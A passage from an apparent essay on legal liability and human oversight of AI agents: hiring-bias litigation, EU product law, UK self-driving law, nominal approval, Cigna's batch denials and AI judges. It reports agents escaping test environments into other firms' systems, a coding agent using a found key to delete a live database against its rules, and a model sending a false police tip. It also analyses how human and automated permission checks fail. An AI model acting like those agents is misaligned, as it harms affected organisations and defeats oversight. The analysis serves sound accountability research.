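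Workday has kept trying to narrow the case. On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss new claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One claim is that the software can screen out disabled people by using signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Lin also allowed claims under California law from people outside California who had applied for jobs in other states and countries, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

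Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest stage of the case. On 10 November, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that its customers choose which features to switch on and how to set them up, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. According to Mills, the court will hear the motion to break up the group on 9 March 2027.

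The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Whether rejected applicants can sue as a group matters because few could pay on their own for experts to analyse the software. If the analysis cost $600,000, for example, 15,000 people could split it for $40 each. If they have to sue separately, Workday may never have to explain most of the rejections, even if the law requires it to.

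Workday's defence has some basis, because an employer that sets the software to reject anyone without a degree has made its own decision, which the vendor may know nothing about. But the same vendor's ranking may determine which applicants recruiters at hundreds of employers look at first. Holding the vendor and the employer each liable for its own part would suit such cases better than looking for a single decision-maker, and discrimination law allows that if Lin's theory holds up.

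### What European product law adds

The European Union has made it easier to sue software developers for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including cloud-based AI software, as a product and the developer as the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It exempts open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

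Suppose the infusion pump contained an AI system that adjusted the dose and learned to give too much. In an EU country, the patient would have to prove an injury, a defect and a link between them. That is hard if the evidence is inside the manufacturer's computers, so the directive helps in several ways:

1. If the patient has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
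2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
3. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

Courts must also take account of a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. This partly answers Matthias's worry about a lift that changes its own settings, since the manufacturer could be liable without having predicted the change. But Matthias's stranded executive couldn't claim for missing a meeting, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial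 loss. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt for the same reason, and it doesn't cover discrimination either.

Manufacturers also remain exempt from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The company's own ignorance of the defect isn't enough. But manufacturers will have good reason to try this defence for AI systems whose workings nobody fully understands.

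The directive is much less help with the hospital's purchasing agent. A patient could argue that the purchasing software was defective because it gave failure rates too little weight, but the connection between its choice and the injury is less direct than with a faulty dose. The patient would more naturally complain that the hospital used the software carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have let a court presume a causal link between a hospital's breach of its duty of care and what the AI did, if the victim showed that the breach had occurred and had probably influenced the AI. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against organisations that use AI carelessly therefore still depend on each country's own rules about fault.

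### Who answered when agents broke loose

In July and August 2026 it emerged that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. One of them, an OpenAI agent, broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models also got out onto the internet and breached other organisations, and that nobody could say with confidence who was liable.

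Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has been much more definite. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He added that when companies had claimed an AI system was out of control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises his view that software doesn't become responsible because a business gives it the power to act.

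This statement describes how the FTC intends to enforce existing law, and no court has endorsed it. It is also narrower than it sounds. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that a developer isn't liable just because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. Brinsa takes the two positions together to mean that responsibility depends on what a company directed, knew and controlled. A developer could therefore be held responsible for a test it ran itself but not for everything its customers do.

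By the beginning of October the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The investigation reportedly covers the companies' safety controls, their handling of consumers' data and the agents that got out of their test environments (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). News of it came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary agreement on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can also enforce voluntary promises like this.

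The FTC planned to demand testimony from top executives, according to International Business Times' *The FTC Is Reportedly Opening a Major Probe* (2026). So even when only a company is likely to pay, individuals may have to explain what happened. That would give the companies whose systems the agents entered some of the answerability that a fine alone can't provide.

Criminal law is a poorer fit. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm, testifying about rogue AI to a US Senate subcommittee, agreed that an agent's actions aren't independent of its creators but doubted that hacking laws could deal with them. The main federal statute applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended the agent to attack systems inside a test, which isn't the same as intending it to enter Hugging Face's systems. A person who did what the agent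 did would probably have committed a crime, but perhaps nobody at OpenAI committed one.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules, although members of Congress are drafting bills. Lawsuits would be more likely to work if the law were clearer. For example, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for containing the test carelessly, but American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

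A database deletion in April 2026 is a harder case for Ferguson's comparison with a tool, because the agent broke explicit safety rules set by the company using it. According to Brinsa, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working in a test area, but when a login problem stopped it, it found a key to PocketOS's cloud storage in an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume in about nine seconds. This erased the company's live database and its backups.

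The agent then wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. This gave PocketOS an account of what had happened but didn't restore any data, and PocketOS was the first to bear the loss. Several companies could have prevented it. PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it, the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion, and Cursor and Anthropic had supplied an agent that broke its instructions. A court would have to decide how careless each had been and what their contracts allowed. "It did what it was told" is false in this case, but Ferguson's broader point still holds because people gave the agent its access.

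Sometimes the company that made the model is also the one using it, so it is clear who must answer. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked the tip as spam. Anthropic explained the incident in October and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Although the practical harm was small, Anthropic had to explain and correct what its model did, and faced public criticism.

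### A company in place of the driver

In these incidents, people started looking for someone responsible after the harm was done. Some laws decide beforehand who will answer.

A case about a car crash shows why that can help. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system was in a fatal crash while the driver looked for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a Florida jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict came six years after the crash, and another jury might have divided the blame quite differently.

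Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how a car drives itself before the car can use British roads in self-driving mode. The government must be satisfied that the company is of good repute, has enough money and can meet its obligations. The cars must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light, that person commits no driving offence. They are still responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts, and they must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. Some cars will travel without a user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will have to oversee those journeys.

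An earlier law, from 2018, lets victims claim compensation directly from the car's insurer without having to show who was careless. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault, so victims don't have to wait for companies to settle a dispute about the software.

However, the company doesn't face the same criminal liability as a driver. A person who kills someone by dangerous driving can go to prison. If a self-driving car does the same thing, the company may face a fine, an order to put things right or the loss of its authorisation. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the company hid or falsified safety information, and individuals at the company may face charges too. But if the company has been honest and its car kills someone, there may be nobody to send to prison. This seems right if the person in the car had no reason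 to intervene. It also means that a regulator deals with driving that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, not to assign blame. Their findings can improve every car that runs the same software, which punishing one driver would not. The government has planned to have the full scheme in operation in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

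A similar law for hospitals might require a company to take responsibility for each purchasing agent and insure it. Such a law would fit the case of the pumps less well than it fits cars, because a car's company controls most of how the car drives, while a hospital's instructions, spending limits and approved suppliers all affect what its agent buys. If the developer had to answer for every purchase, hospitals would have less reason to set those limits carefully.

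### Naming a person

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had often avoided blame because decisions were collective and nobody was clearly in charge. Since 2016, banks in Britain have had to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. The requirement now covers most financial firms.

The regulator can act against a manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator.

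The regime has already held someone responsible for a software failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready, although he hadn't written the software himself. The bank's fine was about 600 times as large, but Abarca's probably hurt him more than the bank's hurt its individual shareholders.

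The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If a bank's lending agent unlawfully refuses loans, the manager responsible for lending can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't make the decisions. They would have to point to the tests they ordered, the limits they set and what they did when complaints came in. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, considers that its existing rules, including this regime, already apply to AI.

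Senior managers still need to know how much assurance about AI the regulator expects them to have, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked it to publish guidance on this by the end of the year. Firms had complained that managers must show they understand and control risks, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its results. The complaint is fair if "understand" means being able to trace every calculation, but Abarca's case depended on whether the bank had enough evidence that a system would work. Managers can demand such evidence for an AI system without knowing how it reaches each answer.

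In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify its financial reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the reports contain no material falsehoods, and that they have set up and checked the controls that bring important information to them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do it wilfully. Both executives must still certify the reports if AI agents keep the accounts.

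Because prosecutors must prove knowledge, the law protects an executive misled by an AI agent as well as one misled by a dishonest accountant. It is fair not to imprison someone for an error they didn't know about, but the criminal penalty may then not apply when software makes a mistake that no human noticed. The duty to maintain controls covers some of these cases, since an executive who never asked how the agents' work was checked would struggle to defend the certificate.

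Under all these rules, a named person can become a scapegoat, especially if they have the title but no power to change the system. The British regime reduces this risk because regulators consider what the manager could reasonably have done. A company can also protect a manager too well, for example by paying them more to make up for the risk of being penalised, though British rules stop firms from insuring managers against regulatory fines.

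A penalty doesn't have to imply blame. Under another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive may have to give back bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the misconduct was somebody else's. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the authorities had not accused Jenkins of taking part in the company's accounting fraud. A hospital could write a similar rule into its chief executive's contract and take back part of the year's bonus if the purchasing agent buys unsafe equipment. The chief executive would then have a personal reason to check what the agent was buying, and the hospital could impose the penalty without claiming that the chief executive had chosen the equipment.

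## When human approval exists only on paper

A hospital chief executive who could lose a bonus over unsafe equipment might tell the AI purchasing agent to get a buyer's approval before every order. Each contract would then have a human name on it. But if the agent has compared two hundred suppliers overnight and the buyer has ninety seconds to review the result, the buyer will probably approve whatever the agent suggests. This is nominal approval, meaning sign-off by someone who lacks the time, knowledge or power to decide otherwise. The buyer's signature still binds the hospital and gives a court somebody to question, but it is much less clear that it protects patients.

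### Formal and real authority

Economists described this problem long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over what it does.

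In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent looks into the options. Until someone investigates, all the options look alike and at least one is terrible, so nobody wants to choose at random. The principal learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who knows the options picks the best one. A principal who doesn't know them accepts the agent's recommendation, because it is likely to be better than doing nothing. The agent therefore decides in fact with probability

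(1 − E) × e

Suppose the hospital's agent works out the options 90% of the time, so e is 0.9. The buyer might understand half of the purchases, or only one in twenty.

| Buyer's chance of being informed (E) | Buyer really chooses | Agent really chooses | Neither knows enough, so no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |

The buyer has the same formal authority in both rows and approves every purchase.

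An uninformed buyer who signs isn't necessarily being lazy, because in this model signing is the buyer's best choice. How much the hospital loses depends on how closely the agent's aims match its own. Suppose the best purchase is worth £10,000 to the hospital. If the agent's favourite is worth £9,000, a fall in E from 0.5 to 0.05 costs the hospital an average of £855 per purchase. If the agent's favourite is worth only £2,000, the same fall costs £3,690.

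The model also suggests that people will pay less attention as their agents improve. If the agent finds its £9,000 favourite half the time, an uninformed buyer can expect £4,500, and knowing the best purchase, worth £10,000, adds £5,500. If the agent always finds its favourite, that knowledge adds only £1,000, so a busy buyer would sensibly spend the time on something else. Aghion and Tirole add that overloaded principals lose control in the same way, and that urgent decisions shift real authority to subordinates.

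They see one advantage in an inattentive boss, because subordinates work harder on proposals that nobody is likely to overrule. Software doesn't obviously need this encouragement, so an organisation may lose less by interfering with an AI agent than with an employee.

Even an ignorant principal can have some power. If one of the agent's possible proposals would do harm, the principal can refuse to sign until the agent provides evidence that the proposal in front of them isn't that one. A buyer who knows nothing about infusion pumps can still insist on seeing their failure rates. But this works only if the buyer can check that the figures are true.

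### One dangerous request

An E of 0.05 is about how badly people did in one experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how carefully people answer these requests. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

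Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. An automated check, in which software reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring human approval as well as the automated check would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

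Anthropic sells the product and was about to make the automated check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had nothing to lose if the command ran, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But Anthropic's data on real use also suggest that approval by users isn't very protective. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose different settings for different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

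Users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of them were bad. Many users also try to avoid the requests, which is more telling. In Anthropic's data, 62% had either used a mode that skips them or told the software not to ask again about system commands.

The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when an earlier version let a dangerous command through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said gave permission. Whether the user gave permission is a question of authority more than of computing, and the user can often answer it best because it depends on what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

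### Approving plans, steps and aims

The users who approve nearly every request reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Perhaps people are better at authorising aims than steps, because they know what they want even when they can't follow how the software is doing it.

Users may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, though, rather than because they noticed a danger. Plans are easy to change before the work starts. The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a plan that would delete a database, because the experiment tested dangerous commands, not dangerous plans.

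A plan is also more specific than an aim, and authorising only an aim has a serious drawback. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people were asked to report ten rolls of a die. They earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

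| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same percentages among those who did.

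Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows one, report six", but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave that to the program. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes dishonesty morally easier, because people can profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to lie.

People weren't setting the dial at random, even though the 15% honesty rate is close to the roughly 14% that chance would produce with one honest setting out of seven. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people. However, the stakes were tiny, with a maximum of 60 cents, and a company's directors have more to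 fear from discovery.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. In the die task, there was no clear sign that they asked the machine to cheat more often than they asked the person. The agents differed more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Three other models also mostly complied. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's instruction, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every kind of task.

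*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people who delegated to artificial agents became more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss, so handing a decision to software doesn't always make people behave worse. But in a firm where cheating is profitable, replacing staff with compliant software removes people who might have refused to cheat. The approval of whoever gives the instruction then matters more, because nobody further down is likely to object.

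An aim like "cut costs" resembles the dial, because the directors can approve it without deciding what patients should put up with. A plan to buy the cheaper pumps, save £60,000 and accept about three more failures is harder to sign without thinking. People may therefore do best to authorise something more specific than an aim but broader than a single step, with the main trade-offs written out.

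### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

The batch refusals at the health insurer Cigna show what can happen when approving quickly also saves money. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a news organisation, and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna's doctors did this. Cigna had a list of the illnesses for which it would pay for particular tests and treatments. A computer program picked out claims that didn't match the list and passed them to a doctor to sign the refusals. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

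Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. At the reported 1.2 seconds each, the refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 30,000 hours if each had taken six minutes. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created its PXDX system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

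Former executives said that refusing a claim after a proper review can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying many small claims without question had been cheaper. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than that, so the refusals would save money only if nobody looked at the claims closely.

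Nick van Terheyden, a patient who was also a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone examining the patient's records.

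The doctors who signed had formal authority over these claims, but the people who wrote PXDX's list had decided which claims to refuse. PXDX only compared codes with that list. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna was entitled to reject. The list may have been medically sound, but the letters to patients named a doctor who hadn't opened their file, not the people who had written the list. The recruiter in Walton's hiring case similarly signed decisions under a standard that came from elsewhere.

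Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that the case could determine whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires, or only a human can. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that PXDX hadn't handled the claims of three of the six patients who sued. Cigna gave evidence that it sends a particular letter after each PXDX refusal and had sent none to these three. The three suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PXDX, but had no evidence. They could still sue over the refusals, but not over the use of PXDX.

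The judge let other patients continue with a claim that Cigna had broken the terms of its plans by leaving medical decisions to an algorithm, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). The filings listed in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* end with an order of dismissal on 13 August 2026, one day after a joint filing by the two sides. There was no trial, so the case didn't resolve whether 1.2 seconds can count as a review. It did show how hard it is for patients to tell whether a person has considered their insurance claim.

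### The person nearest the machine

Nominal approval can also be unfair to the person who gives it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel misled the operators into thinking it had closed. They got much of the blame for what they did next.

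The buyer who approves the pumps could end up in this position. When the pumps fail, the records will show that a human approved them, but may not show that the buyer had ninety seconds to decide and no failure rates to consult. The hospital could then treat the purchase as one employee's mistake, even though its managers chose how many orders the buyer had to approve.

Laws can encourage approval that exists only on paper. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies depend on people doing this well, but most of the evidence Green reviewed suggests they can't. Green argues that such rules make faulty algorithms look safe and shift blame from the agencies and companies behind them to front-line staff. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems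 with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "have many cases to review".

Some workers have no say in a decision, even on paper, but must still explain the result. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could overrule the software and regarded the final decision as theirs, but the five finance workers had to tell customers whether software had approved their loans. One of them said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry", when the system accepted one customer and refused another in a very similar situation.

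These customers can talk to a human, as the patient wants to after the pumps fail, but the conversation does little for them if the employee doesn't know the reasons for the result and can't change it. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought this should count in the customers' favour, but the system gave them little opportunity to say so.

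In the management jobs, workers could sometimes disagree with the software, but doing so had a downside for them. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but it's easy to see why it would discourage people from refusing. Suppose a reviewer who follows a bad recommendation suffers one unit of trouble, because everyone else would have followed it too, while a reviewer who wrongly rejects a good one suffers ten. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding trouble will follow the software unless they are more than about 91% sure that it's wrong, even though they are formally free to refuse every time.

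### Keeping people in charge so that they stay informed

If reviewers stop paying attention because their decisions don't matter, one remedy is to let people make the decisions. Miller (2020) describes the underlying worry that giving an AI system too much authority can reduce people's motivation. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans developed this argument in a 2020 model in which an organisation chooses whether a person or an AI system has the final say. The AI's choices may suit the organisation better, but the person will make an effort to learn about the options only if that effort is likely to affect the result.

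Suppose the purchasing agent chooses suitable equipment 94% of the time. A buyer who makes the final choice talks to the nurses first and, with the agent's advice, chooses suitable equipment 96% of the time. If the agent decides and the buyer only confirms the order, the buyer stops talking to the nurses, and the success rate falls back to 94%. In this case, the hospital should leave the choice to the buyer, even if the agent chooses better than the buyer would without its advice.

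Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an organisation may sometimes want a less reliable AI system. For example, a driver whose car almost never makes a mistake has little reason to watch the road, and may not be ready when it does make one. A car that needed help more often would keep the driver alert.

This argument for human authority is good but temporary, because it depends on people finding out things that the machine doesn't know. If the agent learns to question the nurses itself and gets 98% of choices right, the hospital would do worse by leaving the decision to a buyer who is right 96% of the time. The argument also doesn't justify nominal approval, which gives the buyer no more reason to talk to the nurses than if the agent bought on its own.

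### Making approval real

Defenders of human approval can reply that all this shows only that organisations design it badly. Nobody would expect a judge to decide a case in 1.2 seconds. If people had fewer decisions to make, more time and real power to refuse, their approval might be worth something.

Reducing the number of decisions is the easiest change. If the purchasing agent places 400 orders a week and the buyer has ten hours for them, each order gets a minute and a half. Grouping the orders into ten purchasing plans would give each plan an hour. But a plan leaves out detail, so the buyer relies more on the agent's summary. Someone, or more likely another program, also has to check that the agent follows the plan. Anthropic's study suggests that reducing the number of requests won't be enough, because even testers who had seen few requests approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

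People often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people missed fewer rare targets if they had short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback. Airports similarly add fake weapons to the X-rays their staff check. A hospital could put an occasional bad order in the buyer's queue and tell the buyer afterwards whether they caught it. This would keep the buyer alert and give the hospital a rough estimate of E.

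It may also help if people think before they see the machine's recommendation. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, and made others wait for it. Both groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice straight away with an explanation. But they liked these arrangements less, so a company that lets its staff choose how to work may not get the benefit.

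Giving reviewers more time helps only if they get enough of it. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards showed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to ProPublica reporting reposted by PNHP. That was 200 times the average for a PXDX refusal, but company doctors still complained that they couldn't do the job well.

The best evidence that human approval can work outside a laboratory comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the scores when they were wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff also had information from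 the callers and the families' records, and deciding was a real part of their job. Buyers who could phone the ward and reject an order without having to defend themselves would be in a similar position. A hospital could encourage this by asking them for reasons when they approve an order as well as when they refuse one.

Some approval can come afterwards. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts first and the principal steps in only if the mistake costs more than undoing it. If cancelling a contract costs £15,000, the hospital would let a £5,000 mistake stand and reverse a £50,000 one. By checking a daily sample of the size worked out earlier, one reviewer could track how often the agent goes wrong. Approving purchases afterwards would be fine for office furniture, but dangerous for pumps that may injure someone before the reviewer gets to them.

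These remedies work best when people can recognise a bad decision by examining it properly, which they often won't be able to do under cognitive abundance. A hospital buyer who spends an hour on a plan to purchase pumps won't spot a flaw that no human engineer could find. But the buyer can still notice that the plan sacrifices safety to save money in a way the hospital never agreed to, and can refuse to sign until independent tests of the pumps arrive.

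Where even that is impossible, the hospital would do better to stop asking buyers to approve the orders. Instead, a director could sign an authorisation for the agent to buy on its own, after reviewing its test results, its spending limit and who can stop it. One person can consider all that in an afternoon, and a director, unlike the buyer, has the power to refuse.

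## Whether some decisions need a human even if machines decide better

Few people would mind if an agent ordered pumps without a human reading the order, as long as a director had good reason to trust the agent, but many would mind if a court sent somebody to prison without a human hearing the evidence. Some would still mind if the machine judged better than people do, because they think a human morally must decide. Real cases are poor tests of this moral objection, because people who object to a machine usually also doubt that it works.

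### Two courts

Suppose a hospital accuses a nurse of stealing morphine, and she could stand trial in either of two courts with the same laws and powers. One has a human judge and the other an AI system, which asks sensible questions and gives its real reasons in words she can follow. Each court tries 10,000 people a year, of whom 2,000 are innocent, and the AI court makes half as many mistakes.

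| | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 100 | 300 |
| AI judge | 50 | 150 |

In this story the AI court's verdicts count as verdicts, the law permits them, and the court works better. If there is still a reason to give the nurse a human judge, it must be a moral one.

Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer. In an experiment that Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia published in 2022, the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and a decision they could interpret. So part of the worry may be about machines that don't listen or explain, and the second court does both. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for humans may fade in time. Courts have to care about how fair they seem,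 but people's perceptions of fairness don't settle whether the AI court would wrong the nurse.

### A judge who could be in the dock

One answer is that the nurse should be judged by somebody who could be in her place. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged too. A juror who convicts the nurse today could be tried next year under the same law, by people much like the nurse, and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule. An AI judge will never stand trial for stealing morphine, so it would have power over the nurse without ever being subject to the same power. The paper concludes that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

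In a later article, Brennan-Marquez describes the argument as a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become better by every measure of results. The article adds that reversible roles make mercy possible. On this view, mercy is essential to a humane legal system and no one could automate it, even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles serve other ends, which AI judges might achieve in a different way. One of these ends could be restraint. Human judges are tempted to see defendants as a different sort of person, so they may need to remember that they could be defendants themselves, but an AI judge without that temptation would not need the reminder.

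This reply works well if the nurse only wants fair treatment, but less well if she objects to the relationship itself, as someone might object to having even a kind master. Human courts don't fully provide the equality she wants either. A judge with a good salary and no history of addiction could be put on trial, but probably won't be. Human judges may well show more mercy to people who remind them of their own children. A country could also keep human mercy without human trials by letting a person shorten any sentence the AI court passes.

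### A line back to the governed

The nurse's fellow citizens have a stake in the trial too, because the court acts in their name. The philosopher David Estlund considered why experts shouldn't simply rule everyone else, and put the objection in one question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies a similar objection to algorithms. The argument goes roughly like this:

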